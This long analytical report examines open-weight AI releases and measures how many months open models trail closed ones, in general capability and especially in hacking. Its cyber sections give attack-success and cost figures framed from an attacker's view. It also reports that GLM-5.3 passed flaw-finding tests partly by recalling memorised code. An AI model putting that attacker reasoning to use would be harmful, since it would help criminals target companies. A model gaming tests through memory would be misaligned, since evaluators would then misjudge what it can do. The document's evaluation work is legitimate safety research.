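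Amazon and Nvidia can profit from open models without charging for them. Nvidia hopes that models people can customise will increase demand for its chips. Amazon says its customers asked for open weights so they could run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) adds that they particularly wanted one from an American provider. But many of those customers will probably rent Ergo from Amazon anyway. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon is previewing a fast version on its own new chips that writes 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. Downloading the weights doesn't give customers access to those chips.

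Companies also publish weights to build their reputation, especially those that few foreigners had heard of two years ago. Chan argues that a developer can extend its influence through wide adoption even if it cannot serve all the users itself. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, because he wants the centre of open development to be in the United States.

Governments also encourage publication. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for open source, collaboration and sharing. The European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risks. The exemption therefore probably helps small models like Glimmer more than models near the frontier.

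These companies' commercial positions explain more of what they do than their stated reasons, which are mostly access and customer choice. OpenAI, Google and Meta generally withhold the weights of frontier models they can sell.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Some of the companies that publish their best models have started to take precautions before releasing the weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly higher than the leading American models in its comparison. GLM-5.3 was weaker at building attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*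 (2026). Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. The company argued that a world with open attack surfaces must also have open defenses.

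Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as Cornelißen reported. It released them under its own licence, although its smaller model *GLM-5.3-Flash* kept the permissive MIT licence. The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to test the model and train it to refuse malicious requests, but the company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. The delay was also probably too short for volunteers to fix more than a small part of the flaws a new model could find.

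Z.ai could have made a different choice during training. Its model card describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as emergent, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai may still have been surprised by how much the model improved.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

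Moonshot made a different choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the company's account, which Maier (2026) summarises in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model became steadily better at exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased post-training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

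Moonshot then measured the effect on its own benchmark, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model receives the program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot published solved 81.0%.

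The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin reports that the older Kimi K3 had a success rate of only 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up just a sixth of the improvement between the two models. An 81% success rate is still very high for a model that anyone can download. Nobody outside the company can check the comparison, because Moonshot did not publish the stronger version.

The cut mattered more when K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. Its full version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which Moonshot measured at 85.7%, but the published version did not. On this test, at least, the release added little to what people could already download.

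Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters report. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its rule on weights lets it publish more dangerous models as closed developers release more dangerous ones. If closed developers delayed those releases, Moonshot would have to wait longer too.

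This counts only slightly against premise 3 of the futility argument, that the leader's actions have almost no effect on when a capability spreads. The rule is voluntary and does not bind DeepSeek or anyone else.

Safety may not have been Moonshot's only reason. The White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

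### Chinese and American policy

The Chinese government encourages open release but has not ruled out restricting it. In a July speech, Xi put openness first and then called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that people can control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Earlier that month, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. American models such as Claude Mythos had added to the officials' concern about protecting Chinese technology. Some analysts thought a change in the rules might be imminent (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). As of mid-August, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

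The draft export controls of October would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. Their effect on open-weight models depends largely on how officials define such a tool. GLM-5.3 can write a web page and also find a vulnerability in the Linux kernel. If it counts, a Chinese company may need permission before it puts a similar model on Hugging Face, where foreigners can download it. The rules will hardly affect open-weight models if they cover only specialised hacking products.

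The US government has treated American open-weight models more leniently than closed ones. In early August, the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government tests before release that would exempt American open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The tests would cover closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), though open-weight models might have to undergo them later if they made a breakthrough. In October the government had still not published the testing framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered.

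The exemption is hard to justify as protection against misuse, because developers can fix or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. It makes more sense if officials believe that American open-weight models are not yet very dangerous, or want them to compete with Chinese ones. Even so, the White House's August list of 15 critical technologies omitted open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

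By mid-October, the US government had not banned Chinese models or put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes a narrower approach that combines bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American alternatives. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in *Lawfare*, that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

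### Whether publication will continue

Chinese developers have continued to release open models, Webster notes, though people have been predicting an end to the releases since R1. The commercial reasons for these releases remain strong. Chinese developers are still short of chips, and Amazon and Nvidia benefit when customers run open models on their hardware. Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry, and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that open ecosystems win in the long run.

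Money is the most obvious reason for doubt. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, its shares fell by nearly 4%. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said the company was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing" and expected growing use of agents to increase its losses. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of that demand, but it also lets them take paying customers.

A company might also stop publishing its weights if it overtakes Anthropic, because customers would then pay a high price for its model. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Wonder suggests that even a long-standing advocate of open release may do this. Moonshot would be more tempted to withhold its weights if it had more chips, because it could then serve those customers itself.

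These pressures would probably affect companies at different times. If DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each independently had a 50% chance of ceasing to publish weights within a year, the chance that all four would stop would be about 6%. A Chinese government order, however, could stop all four in a day. Existing weights would stay public, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model until Amazon, Mistral or another foreign publisher released a better one.

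At least one company will probably keep publishing strong general models through 2027, because many companies now have a reason to. It is less certain that these models will have strong hacking skills. Z.ai delayed a release because of such skills, Moonshot trained some of them out, and the Chinese government is drafting rules about them. The best open-weight models may therefore keep improving at ordinary work while their publishers hold back more of the skills useful to attackers.

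## How far open models trail closed ones overall

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 place the best open-weight models five weeks to ten months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's December 2026 figure of three months is toward the low end of that range. Analysts disagree mainly because they use different tests and rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

### Looking backward and looking forward

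The vertical gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open score on a given day. The horizontal gap is the number of days since a closed model first reached the best open score. Most published lags are horizontal gaps.

A horizontal gap measures the age of the closed models that the public can now match, but it doesn't predict how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched. These two periods can differ a great deal, as they did for GPT-5.

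The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, a statistical model estimates the capability needed to score 50% and how steeply scores rise around that point. It then estimates the capability that best fits each AI model's results, so an AI model can get an ECI score without results on every benchmark.

GPT-5 scores 150.0 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, the best open model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which scores 144.8. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score less than four months earlier. But no open model reached 150 until Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release.

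Suppose that the closed frontier rises by *g*<sub>c</sub> points a year, the open frontier rises by *g*<sub>o</sub>, and the vertical gap is *V* points. Then

backward-looking lag = *V* / *g*<sub>c</sub>

forward-looking wait = *V* / *g*<sub>o</sub>

The two are equal only if the best open and closed models improve at the same speed. Open models took so long to match GPT-5 because they improved slowly that winter.

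A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights wants to know how long other models will take to match it, which nobody can measure in advance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) forecasts this wait for Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The model had no ECI score, so scaling01 estimated one of 161. If the trend of the best Chinese models continued, they would match that score in March 2027, 11 months after the release. The steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave about nine months. Looking backward, Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, was only about five months behind.

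### Why 8 points became four months

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (given as three in the headline), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in capability at any given time was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found an average lag of four months and an average difference of 8 points. Given the uncertainty in the earlier estimate, this is weak evidence that the lag had grown.

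The two May figures do not seem to fit together. Epoch AI found that the closed frontier had risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for ties. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples of the benchmark results and recalculates every score. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, even if the closed model scores higher in all the others.

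When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. Rounding could explain the remaining difference, because a gap of 7.5 points would round to 8 but correspond to only 6.4 months.

The tie rule counts an open model as having caught up when we can no longer be confident that the older closed model is better. This is a reasonable test, but it always resolves uncertainty in the open model's favor, which matters more when the data are poorer. An open model with few test results has a very uncertain score, so it more easily counts as level with a stronger rival. Six months is a better central estimate for that period.

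The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap would have taken 16 months to cross. If closed developers speed up, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in capability stays the same.

### The same model on different tests

The choice of tests matters even more than the rule for ties. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

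CAISI used a simpler relative of the method behind the ECI. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has capability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the probability that the model succeeds is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI estimated capability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

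DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when DeepSeek compared them on tests it chose itself. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and found the model closer to GPT-5, from August 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had reported that the model scored on standard coding tests between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old.

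Many news reports and company announcements use another scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used it to calculate the lag of each open model that set a new record among open models. The table compares the lags, in months, of three models on the day each was announced. Its ECI figures use the September data and count from the first closed model with an equal or higher score, with no allowance for ties.

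| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own choice | 2 | 0.6 to 2 (coding only) | 0.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| US government tests | 8 | 6 | – |
| ECI | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.4 |

The 0.2 figure for Kimi K3 is generous. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

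According to scaling01, the Artificial Analysis index has a similar slant because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it. scaling01 says it measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. The index may be the best guide for a company that wants a cheap programming assistant, but it is less useful for estimating how soon every capability of a closed model becomes public, because open developers have concentrated on the skills it tests.

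The ECI and the US government tests give very similar results for the two models they both cover, so Epoch AI's average lag of four months and CAISI's eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro conflict much less than they seem to. Epoch AI allowed for ties and tracked whichever open model was best on each day. Four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has a higher ECI score and was only five months behind by the strict count.

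Even the ranking of open models depends on the version of an index. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the end of April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52, while GPT-5.5 led with 60. By June, on version 4.1 of the index, yaroslavvb listed DeepSeek V4 Pro as having beaten every earlier open model, which includes Kimi K2.6.

The Artificial Analysis index can also make an open model look worse. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on it but only 3.5 months behind on the ECI. yaroslavvb warns that the current version's tests are too hard for older models to rank them reliably. Cloutier and colleagues tried to avoid this by using different tests for each period and setting the period's best result to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, seven months older, scored 95.5.

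### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can look up the questions in a public benchmark, and copies of them end up in training data. Developers can also train a model on very similar tasks. Either way, the model's score rises by more than its general ability. Testers keep the questions in private benchmarks secret to prevent this.

As of roughly May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. These estimates come from about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model first reaching a score threshold and an open model reaching it, with thresholds set at every 5% on each benchmark. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

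CAISI's results show the same pattern within single models. In PortBench, CAISI's private benchmark, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. GPQA Diamond is a public set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 44% |
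| GLM-5.2 | 91% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 78% |

Training towards public tests is the obvious explanation, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that open developers do more of it. In *Import AI 465*, Clark saw signs of it in Kimi K3, which scored exceptionally well but seemed brittle elsewhere. But PortBench is also harder than GPQA, and when every good model scores above 90% on a test, a better one has little room to show its lead. A new, harder public test might reveal much of the same gap.

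*WeirdML*, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed an earlier gap that general indexes did not show. On the ECI, DeepSeek R1 passed OpenAI's o1-preview after four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, open models had still not caught up with that generation of OpenAI's models after 11 months. They had also taken over a year to match GPT-4.

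Private tests can exaggerate the lag too. Testers often run open models through other hosting companies to keep their questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. The questions are also not equally secret from every developer. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers must send their questions to a closed developer's servers to test its model.

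CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and it checked the setup by reproducing the developers' published GPQA scores. Bad hosting therefore cannot explain the lags of six to eight months that it measured. I am more cautious about the 10-month lag at the top of the private range.

### Closed models that outsiders cannot test

Published figures cover only public models, and Epoch AI warns that this may understate the lag. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected customers got it on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable, on 9 June. Measuring the lag from Fable 5's release leaves out the three and a half months in which Anthropic already had a similar model.

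Whether the lag should include those months depends on the question. For a customer who wants to know how much better the paid models are, the lag should be measured from the public release date. The futility argument compares publishing weights with withholding them, so it should measure the lag from when the developer could first have published them. That lag is longer than the published estimates.

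The dates used for open models introduce a smaller error. Moonshot and Z.ai have sometimes published weights about two weeks after announcing a model, so measuring the lag to the announcement understates it.

### Uneven jumps

The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 15 July 2026 the best open model on the ECI was GLM-5.2, with 152.0 points, and the lag had reached almost eight months. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. Open models had gained 5.3 points in a month, which usually takes the closed frontier four and a half months. The gap in ECI scores fell from 10.5 points to 5.2.

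Companies and commentators usually calculate the lag on the day an open model is released, when the lag is shortest. If a new open leader arrives every *k* months and is *L* months behind on its first day, the average lag over time is *L* + *k*/2. With a new leader every two months, the average is one month longer than the announced lag.

Raschka's figures for December seem to include the time since each model's release. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, counting from 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. By the same count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December but only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

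This would also mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 on Raschka's index within five months. The forecast by scaling01 of nine to 11 months for a model like Mythos Preview may therefore be too long. But Raschka uses Artificial Analysis scores, which have tended to show a shorter lag than the ECI in 2026, so the forecast could still be right on the ECI.

### The wait for a home computer

Home users have to wait longer, until a model small enough for their own graphics card reaches the same level. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this wait at a year or less, and ECI scores from 2026 fit that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. The model scored 145.0, and the first closed model to pass that score was o3, almost exactly a year earlier. Compressing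 the weights this much may lower the score a little, so the wait could be slightly over a year.

The extra wait matters most for people who need to keep their activity off other companies' computers, including some criminals.

### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in 2026. Epoch AI's strict count gives an average lag of six months for the start of the year, and CAISI's two assessments give six and eight months. Kimi K3 reduced the ECI lag to 4.4 months in July.

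Other kinds of test give similar results. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Mozilla fitted a lag of 4.4 months to METR's data. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open models can. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking.

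Raschka's figure of three months from December is the newest, but it is probably too low as a measure of general capability. For the three models in the table of lags, the strict ECI lag was two to four times as long as the lag on the Artificial Analysis index. Doubling Raschka's figure, the low end of that range, would give six months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This correction is rough because the index has changed, and the ratio may have changed with it.

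Six months is a better single estimate of the lag than three. Premise 3 of the futility argument is that withholding changes the date only a little. On this estimate, "a little" means about half a year, and it could mean longer for a closed model that is unusually far ahead.

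## The lag in cyber and biological capabilities

The six-month estimate averages many skills, most of them harmless. A developer worried about misuse needs to know the lag in a few dangerous ones, mainly hacking and biology. In hacking, the lag was three to eight months in tests from 2026, depending partly on whether a model had to find a flaw, exploit it or carry out a whole attack. Biology has hardly any comparable tests.

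### Why hacking can have its own lag

Developers decide how much to train their models in hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, while Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so a single estimate of the lag in general ability is unlikely to match the lag in hacking ability for both models.

The best closed models also improve unevenly. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open models can match the closed models released just before such a jump and still take a long time to match those released after it.

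Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. If an attack has *n* steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 32 steps, a model that completes 98.9% of steps finishes 70% of its attacks, while one that completes 93.1% finishes only 10%. The two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. The formula is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and models tend to get stuck on particular ones.

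### The UK study of July 2026

AISI gave open and closed models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suited a technical non-expert such as a data analyst, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Models had five attempts at each task.

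GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed.

AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled at about the same point as Opus 4.5, so by this measure it was almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking.

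AISI combines the two kinds of test to get an overall range of 4 to 7 months. It trusts the network results less, because it has only a few networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The reason makes no difference to an attacker who leaves the model to work alone. But a skilled attacker could take over where the model gets stuck, so the shorter lag on narrow tasks is probably the better guide to what that attacker could do.

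The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

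Low prices may shorten the lag in practice, because an attacker can let a cheap model work for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten security professionals to measure the length of task that models can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed by the same 5.7 months. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to ten months of progress at the recent pace. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up the whole lag by spending more. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that spending more does not always work.

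### Kimi K3's partial successes

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each milestone on the way to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

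*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The strongest closed models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none, so its 32% consists entirely of partial credit. A specialist might be able to finish the model's work, but a novice would still lack the most serious kind of exploit.

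On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. The wide gap between Kimi K3 and the American models corresponds to a lag of only about five months. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps on the same network. Kimi K3 did slightly better in July, but by then the leading closed models had improved by more than 12 steps.

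The institutes call these results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

### First success and reliable success

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Anthropic released that model to selected customers on 7 April and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the lag between first successes was 100 days.

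The lag depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. Mythos Preview completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts at first, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, the two most reliable closed models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If having the capability means succeeding more than half the time, Kimi K3 did not have it, and the lag was still growing.

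Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so the date of a first success depends partly on luck and on how often the testers try. Kimi K3's single success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% (the 95% confidence interval), which includes the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved in April. The difference between 1 and 7 successes is better evidence of a real gap, because two equally good models would differ that much only about 2% of the time.

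Whether first success or reliability matters more depends on the attacker. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, which would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price of $46 per attempt. But AISI's network has no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, whereas a failed attack on a real company may alert its staff. First success is the better measure of the danger from a criminal who can tolerate many failures because he can choose among thousands of poorly defended companies, but an attacker with one well-guarded target needs a model that works reliably.

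Closed models have since solved Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that compute for the fastest run cost an estimated $50. It also notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI has announced Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so how far open models lag on this network is unknown.

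### How far behind is GLM-5.3?

Z.ai's own results showed that GLM-5.3 nearly matched the leading closed models at finding known flaws but was clearly behind at building attacks. On CyberGym, it scored within a point of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests building attacks, it completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, eWeek reports.

Such close scores may mean that CyberGym no longer separates the best models. Models may also remember the code they are tested on. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it does not necessarily give Z.ai an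 advantage. But a test that models can pass partly from memory is a poor measure of how well they would search unfamiliar code.

Epoch AI combines several hacking benchmarks into a separate index. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open models on this index, matching the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In September, CAISI had estimated a lag of about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

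Much of this difference may come from the date from which the lag is measured. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart summarise Epoch AI's result as a match with closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that the lag is measured back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months earlier. Measured from that announcement, the lag would be four to five months, close to CAISI's figure.

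ExploitBench scores also point to a lag of about four months. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both from April. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August, just below Mythos Preview. Scores from different testers may not be fully comparable, but other tests support a large improvement over GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) got the model to build working exploits for Firefox.

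Anthropic reached a similar conclusion. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in public hands. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for mandatory safety tests, so it has reasons to stress the danger, but Z.ai's own ExploitBench score is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

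The lag is longer for complete attacks. GLM-5.3 finished 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had finished 9 of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for the model, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

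| Test | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| First completion of The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 3 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI's September estimate | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, combined hacking score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular, first comparable progress | GLM-5.3 | 8 |

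These results do not show whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general capability. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's headline figures put open models six to seven months behind in hacking and an average of four months behind overall, but its stricter count put the overall lag at six months. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for the lag in hacking, and it is almost the same as the range for general capability.

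None of these tests covers Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka put it 93 days behind on a general index, but Moonshot deliberately limited its hacking skills, so its lag in hacking may be longer.

### The thin evidence on biology

No public study seems to have measured the lag in biology as carefully as AISI measured the lag in hacking. The closest comparison from 2026 is by SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. That estimate is too vague to show which lag is longer.

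Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It still did worse than o3, a closed model released that April. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do in biology. The comparison with o3 implies a lag of more than three and a half months for gpt-oss, but it is too old to apply to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

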